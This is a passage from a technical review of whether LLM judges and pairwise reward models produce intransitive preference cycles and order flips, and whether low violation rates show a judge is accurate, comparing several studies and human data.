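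Weak evidence suggests that cycles are uncommon on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues trained all three designs on the same roughly 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of several responses.

| Design | Can it cycle? | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | no | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model | yes | 55.3–56.4% | 69.7–70.1% |
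| Scalar score plus vectors | yes | 57.1–57.6% | 70.7–71.0% |

If cycles mattered much in these data, the designs that can represent them should have a bigger advantage. But the benchmark mainly checks whether good responses beat bad ones, so a cycle among the bad ones wouldn't affect the score. On the older RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues found that their model beat Bradley-Terry by a larger margin, 7.4 points with Gemma 2B but only 1.3 with Llama 3.1 8B. That benchmark compares responses in pairs, so it can't reveal a cycle.

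### Order flips are the nearest evidence

Most pairwise reward models process the two answers as one continuous text. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model's attention and its encoding of word positions treat the first and second answers differently, so their order can affect the verdict. Developers shuffle the order during training, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The ranking model in *LLM-Blender* (2023), the source of the widely used reward model PairRM, gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time. If the only ties are pairs whose verdict changed with the order, fewer than 15% of triads can be inequality violations, but this consistency rate does not limit how many can be strict cycles.

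Other trained comparators often have higher flip rates. *AesRM* (2026), which presents a reward model for videos, also tested an existing pairwise model, UniRM, which flipped on 10.4% of pairs in one set of videos and 29.9% in another. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), where each pair contains one correct and one incorrect formal proof, the specialised judge Selene-1-70B flipped on about 22% of pairs.

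Among the prompted judges that Brocai and Becker tested, those with more flips also had more transitivity violations. The same may well be true of trained models, but it can't be true of the General Preference Model, which never flips.

Some newer pairwise reward models write out their reasoning before they choose. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) describes systems that collect several such verdicts on the same pair and combine them by voting to make the result more stable. Voting should reduce random errors and some of the cycles they cause. It can't remove a cycle that comes from the model's stable preferences, because each pair is still voted on separately.

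These studies could easily add a count of triads. *Sparse Pairwise Re-ranking with Pre-trained Transformers* (2022) did this for duoT5, a model trained to pick which of two documents better matches a search. It ran all 2,450 ordered comparisons among the top 50 results for a search, which cover 19,600 triads, and plotted the share of triads that were transitive.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) counted transitivity violations in triads of candidate solutions to problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as prompted judges. Between 2% and 11% of triads violated transitivity, depending on the judge and on which aspect of the solutions it compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro is one of the few judges released in 2026 with a published triad count, although the count doesn't cover open-ended chatbot answers.

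## Does a low violation rate show that a judge is good?

A low violation rate does not show that a judge is good. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never violates transitivity, because each answer has a fixed length. It also gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first. Judges with fewer violations tend to be more accurate, but the link is too weak to use for choosing between judges of similar ability.

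A judge that always prefers the longer answer exaggerates a real bias. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference for longer outputs as a known problem with automatic evaluators and uses a regression to correct for it. A judge that always preferred the shorter answer would be just as transitive. Reversing every verdict of any judge leaves its violation rate unchanged, so a good judge and one that always gives the opposite verdict have the same rate.

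Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar gap in two small judges that score answers one at a time. Each judge scored 300 short answers three times on a 100-point scale. Llama 3 8B gave 97% of the answers the same score all three times, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92%. Rankings based on these scores would contain almost no cycles. But Llama's scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average of nine human raters, and Qwen's at 0.34, so the more repeatable judge was less accurate. The raters agreed closely with each other, so noise in their ratings doesn't explain the low correlations. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, though, and the judges might do better on answers from a modern model.

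### What a violation does prove

A high violation rate is more informative than a low one. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, every violating triad contains at least one wrong verdict. One wrong verdict affects only n − 2 triads, so a per-triad rate of p gives

$$\text{share of wrong verdicts} \;\ge\; \frac{p\binom{n}{3}}{(n-2)\binom{n}{2}} = \frac{p}{3}$$

A judge that violates transitivity in 9% of triads must be wrong on at least 3% of pairs. But a low violation rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate, since a judge with no violations could be wrong on every pair.

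Feng and colleagues apply the same argument to the number of verdict changes in SAGE. Llama 3.1 8B needs 8.9 changes out of 30 verdicts on the hard set, so at least 30% of its verdicts there are wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the minimum is 14%.

These limits don't hold if the correct verdicts are cyclic. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, counted cycles in match results between 35 characters in a fighting game, where a character can be strong against one opponent and weak against another. They found that 476 of 6,545 triads (7%) were intransitive. Chance results probably caused some of these, but if the rest are real, a perfectly transitive prediction of the winners would be wrong about at least one pairing.

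### Evidence that consistent judges are more accurate

Feng and colleagues compared their 13 judges' SAGE results with the judges' error rates on two benchmarks with known answers, RewardBench 2 and the adversarial part of LLMBar, which pairs a correct answer with a worse one written to look appealing. The rank correlation between order flips and errors was 0.80 for LLMBar and 0.89 for RewardBench 2. For the number of verdict changes, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.88.

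The two sets of correlations are nearly identical because order flips force almost all of the changes. The results therefore mainly show that judges with less order bias make fewer errors. Part of that link is automatic, because when one answer is correct and a judge picks a different answer in each order, one of its two verdicts has to be wrong. General ability could explain much of the rest, since the judges range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and a stronger model is likely to do better on both tests.

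The same judges can rank differently on other kinds of consistency. Feng and colleagues also had the judges score answers separately and checked whether the scores agreed with the pairwise verdicts. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest flips and Llama 3.1 8B had the most, but Gemini's scores and verdicts agreed only 33% of the time, compared with 40% for Llama. Gemini may have given many of the set's similar answers the same score.

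*Who can we trust?* estimates the reliability of eight small judges without using human ratings. Judges with higher estimates formed fewer cycles, with a correlation of 0.90 on news summaries and 0.93 on dialogue replies.

The reliability estimate is itself a measure of consistency, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimate reflects how sharply a judge's probabilities follow the eight judges' combined ranking, and a judge whose preferences form cycles will find any ranking harder to follow. Estimated reliability correlated less strongly with agreement with human ratings, at 0.72 for summaries and 0.67 for dialogue.

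The paper doesn't report the direct correlation between cycles and human agreement, but the published figures limit it. If x is freedom from cycles, y is estimated reliability and z is agreement with people, then

$$r_{xz} \;\ge\; r_{xy}\,r_{yz} - \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

This gives a minimum of about 0.36 for both tasks. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the maximum, which is 0.95 for summaries and 0.90 for dialogue. Among these eight judges, then, those with fewer cycles tended to agree better with people, but the correlation could be weak or very strong. One judge, Llama 3.2 3B, agreed with people far less than most of the others did, and a single outlier can strongly affect a correlation among eight points. The cycle counts for dialogue probably also reflect order bias.

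The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't protect against a bias that the judges share. If most of the judges consistently prefer longer responses, the method can't distinguish them from a correct majority, and the bias can remain in the final ranking.

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues found that transitivity correlated strongly with self-agreement, meaning how little a judge's answers fluctuate, on all three of their tasks. Order stability, by contrast, correlated with human agreement for nearly all the judges and tasks, though more strongly for Llama 3 8B than for Gemma 2 9B. Liu and colleagues recommend transitivity as a proxy for a judge's robustness, which is a more modest claim than saying it indicates accuracy.

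### Evidence that the violation rate is a poor guide

Brocai and Becker tested the link more directly by measuring how well each judge's verdicts reproduced a human ranking of 200 texts. They ran six judges on two collections, for 12 cases in all. The table shows how well five measures predicted ranking accuracy, with p-values corrected for five tests.

| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy | Corrected p-value |
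|---|---|---|
| Order stability, pairs people rated far apart | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Transitivity violations | −0.61 | 0.17 |
| Order stability, all pairs | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Order stability, pairs people rated close | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Share of flips favouring the first text | 0.13 | 0.89 |

Some comparisons between judges show why the correlation for violations isn't higher. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini had nearly the same violation rate on school texts, but their rankings had correlations of 0.69 and 0.83 with the human ranking. Gemma 3 4B violated transitivity more than twice as often as GPT-5.4-nano on those texts, yet its ranking was not significantly worse. On essays, Ministral 3 14B had the fewest violations, but two other judges produced slightly better rankings.

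Brocai and Becker explain this with a simulation of judges that all agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs but made their errors on different pairs. The more errors a judge made on pairs that were far apart, the worse its overall ranking became. A judge that uses a bad rule, such as length, only to settle close pairs can therefore still rank a varied collection well.

Brocai and Becker's result doesn't show that violations and accuracy are unrelated. The correlation of −0.61 is fairly large, and the uncorrected p-value works out to about 0.04. The correlation is also negative in each collection, at −0.54 for school texts and −0.77 for essays. Their practical argument is stronger. They say that if a measure is too noisy to remain significant after correction with 12 cases, it is too noisy for choosing a judge.

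The correlation of 0.90 also calls for caution, because the measure already contains some information about accuracy. When a judge reverses its verdict on two texts that people rate far apart, one of its verdicts almost certainly conflicts with the human ranking. The measure also requires human ratings to identify which pairs are far apart, whereas counting violations requires none.

### Can both findings be right?

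The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. SAGE's results mostly concern order flips, so the closest comparison in Brocai and Becker's table is the 0.56 for order stability on all pairs. The corresponding figures in SAGE are 0.80 and 0.89.

With so few cases, even that gap could be chance. The 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for SAGE's 0.80 and about zero to nearly 0.9 for Brocai and Becker's 0.56. The second interval should probably be even wider, because the 12 cases behind it come from only six judges.

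The judges' range of ability may also matter. Brocai and Becker chose mainly small models, and the accuracy of the models' rankings ranged only from 0.67 to 0.83. When judges perform similarly, measurement noise hides more of any real relationship. SAGE's judges probably differ more in ability, which would make the same relationship easier to see.

The two studies also define accuracy differently. Feng and colleagues use an error rate, which counts every wrong verdict equally, so flips on close pairs raise it. Brocai and Becker use a ranking of 200 texts, which combines many verdicts about each text, so errors on close pairs can cancel out. A judge that often flips on close pairs would therefore do badly on the first measure and reasonably well on the second.

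Neither study separates these explanations. Computing both kinds of accuracy for the same judges on the same answers would be one way to do so. For now, a very high violation rate is a good reason to reject a judge, but a difference of a few percentage points between two judges is weak evidence of which is more accurate.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

A judge's leaderboard can be unstable even when its average verdicts contain no strict cycles. With order swapping, Xu and colleagues found no such cycles among 20 models. They then ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the fixed baseline. Only four models (20%) kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and an average of 61% kept the same position between any two rankings.

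Keeping exactly the same position is a strict test, since a tiny change in win rates can make two closely matched models swap places. Xu and colleagues attribute the instability to intransitivity, but a perfectly transitive judge can also produce it. Suppose a scalar reward model gives model X a score of 6 on each of three questions and gives model Y scores of 9, 9 and 1. Against a baseline that always gets 5, X wins three times and Y twice, so X ranks higher. Against a baseline that always gets 7, X never wins and Y still wins twice, so Y ranks higher. There is no cycle on any question or in the averages. The 20% figure therefore can't be attributed entirely to the judge.

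Xu and colleagues' solution is a round robin, in which every model meets every other and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a ranking. They compared the outcome with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, with and without a correction for length. Converted from their correlations, these are the numbers of model pairs, out of 190, that each method put in the wrong order:

| Method | No length correction | Length correction |
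|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline (AlpacaEval) | 35 | 17 |
| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

The round robin fixed four or five pairs, while correcting for length fixed 17 or 18. A preference for length is transitive, so a transitivity test would have missed the larger problem. The comparison somewhat favours the length correction, because it uses a version of Chatbot Arena that also adjusts for style.

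The Bradley-Terry model probably contributes little to the round robin's gain. When every pair of models meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks them in the same order as their average win rates, so the improvement without length correction must come from the extra opponents.

### Removing cycles from a ranking

If cycles were a major cause of bad rankings, removing them should bring the rankings closer to human ones. Gupta and Kumar tested this on the coherence of news summaries from eight systems. They compared a ranking by win rate with the cycle-free ranking that overrules the fewest verdicts. Their scores convert to the following numbers of pairs, out of 28, in a different order from the human ranking:

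| Judge | Ranked by win rate | Fewest verdicts overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 5 |

The repair fixed one pair for Llama, broke one for GPT-4o-mini and left the other two scores unchanged. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the violations are sparse noise, but a test in which no score changes by more than one pair is weak evidence for that. The scores also appear to be for one overall ranking of the systems, in which cycles from individual documents may already have averaged out. Repairing the ranking for each document separately would be a better test.

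Only about 4% of Mistral Small's triads were cycles, far below the coin-flip rate, yet its ranking was wrong on almost half the pairs, barely better than random. The judge clearly followed a fairly consistent order, but that order had almost nothing to do with the human one. Repairs based only on the judge's own verdicts can't be relied on to fix this.

Whether cycles are worth repairing also depends on what causes them. If a judge has one underlying ranking and makes random errors, overruling a few verdicts could recover that ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this assumption on language models' own choices, including gpt-oss-20b's answers to moral dilemmas. It argues that random errors around a single ranking don't explain the structure of the inconsistencies. If judges' verdicts on answers have similar structure, forcing them into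 one ranking could discard real preferences along with errors.

### Are people more transitive?

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) argues that what matters is how a judge's violation rate compares with that of the people it replaces, because people are inconsistent too. For example, a rate of 5% looks better if those people have a rate of 10%.

SAGE also tested people, but the results can't be compared directly with an LLM judge's flip rate. Twenty graduate students judged answers to 50 of its questions, with the two presentation orders of each pair going to different people. The verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. The second figure is almost the same as Qwen3 235B's flip rate on the hard set, but it measures how often two people disagreed, while Qwen's measures how often one model contradicted itself. The equivalent test for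 LLM judges would give each order to a different model.

The human verdicts also needed 6.5 changes per hard question to become consistent, about 1.5 more than were needed just to resolve conflicts between orders. This excess was no more than 0.9 for any of the 13 LLM judges. But if several people share the 15 pairs for a question, combining their verdicts can create cycles, so the gap doesn't show that individuals are less transitive than models.

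Psychologists have studied individuals directly, mostly with gambles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky had people choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles in which the higher prize came with a lower chance of winning. Some participants chose the higher prize when two gambles were similar but the better chance of winning when they were far apart, which creates a cycle. Tversky had selected the participants because an earlier session suggested they would behave this way, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

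Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged even that conclusion in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They reanalysed Tversky's data, ran a new experiment, and found that nearly all the choices were compatible with preferences that change from moment to moment but are always transitive. Wasson and colleagues applied a similar mixture test to language models' judgments of wrongdoing, and most sets of verdicts failed it. The results aren't directly comparable, because the human test has to allow for sampling error, while Wasson and colleagues could read the models' probabilities directly.

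Large collections of human preferences contain few cycles, at least after averaging. Makhijani and Ugander counted the triads in which majority preferences were intransitive. Across seven elections, 29 of 1,757 triads of candidates (1.7%) were intransitive, and 18 of those 29 came from a single election. Among 100 jokes that people had rated, 90 of 161,700 triads (0.06%) were intransitive.

The researchers got these counts by converting people's rankings into pairs, so each person's preferences were transitive by construction and the cycles come from combining people. The closest LLM figure is from Xu and colleagues, who found no strict cycles in the average win rates of 20 models (1,140 triads). A human figure comparable with a judge's per-triad rate would require one person to compare every pair in a set of chatbot answers, ideally in both orders, and none of these studies did that.
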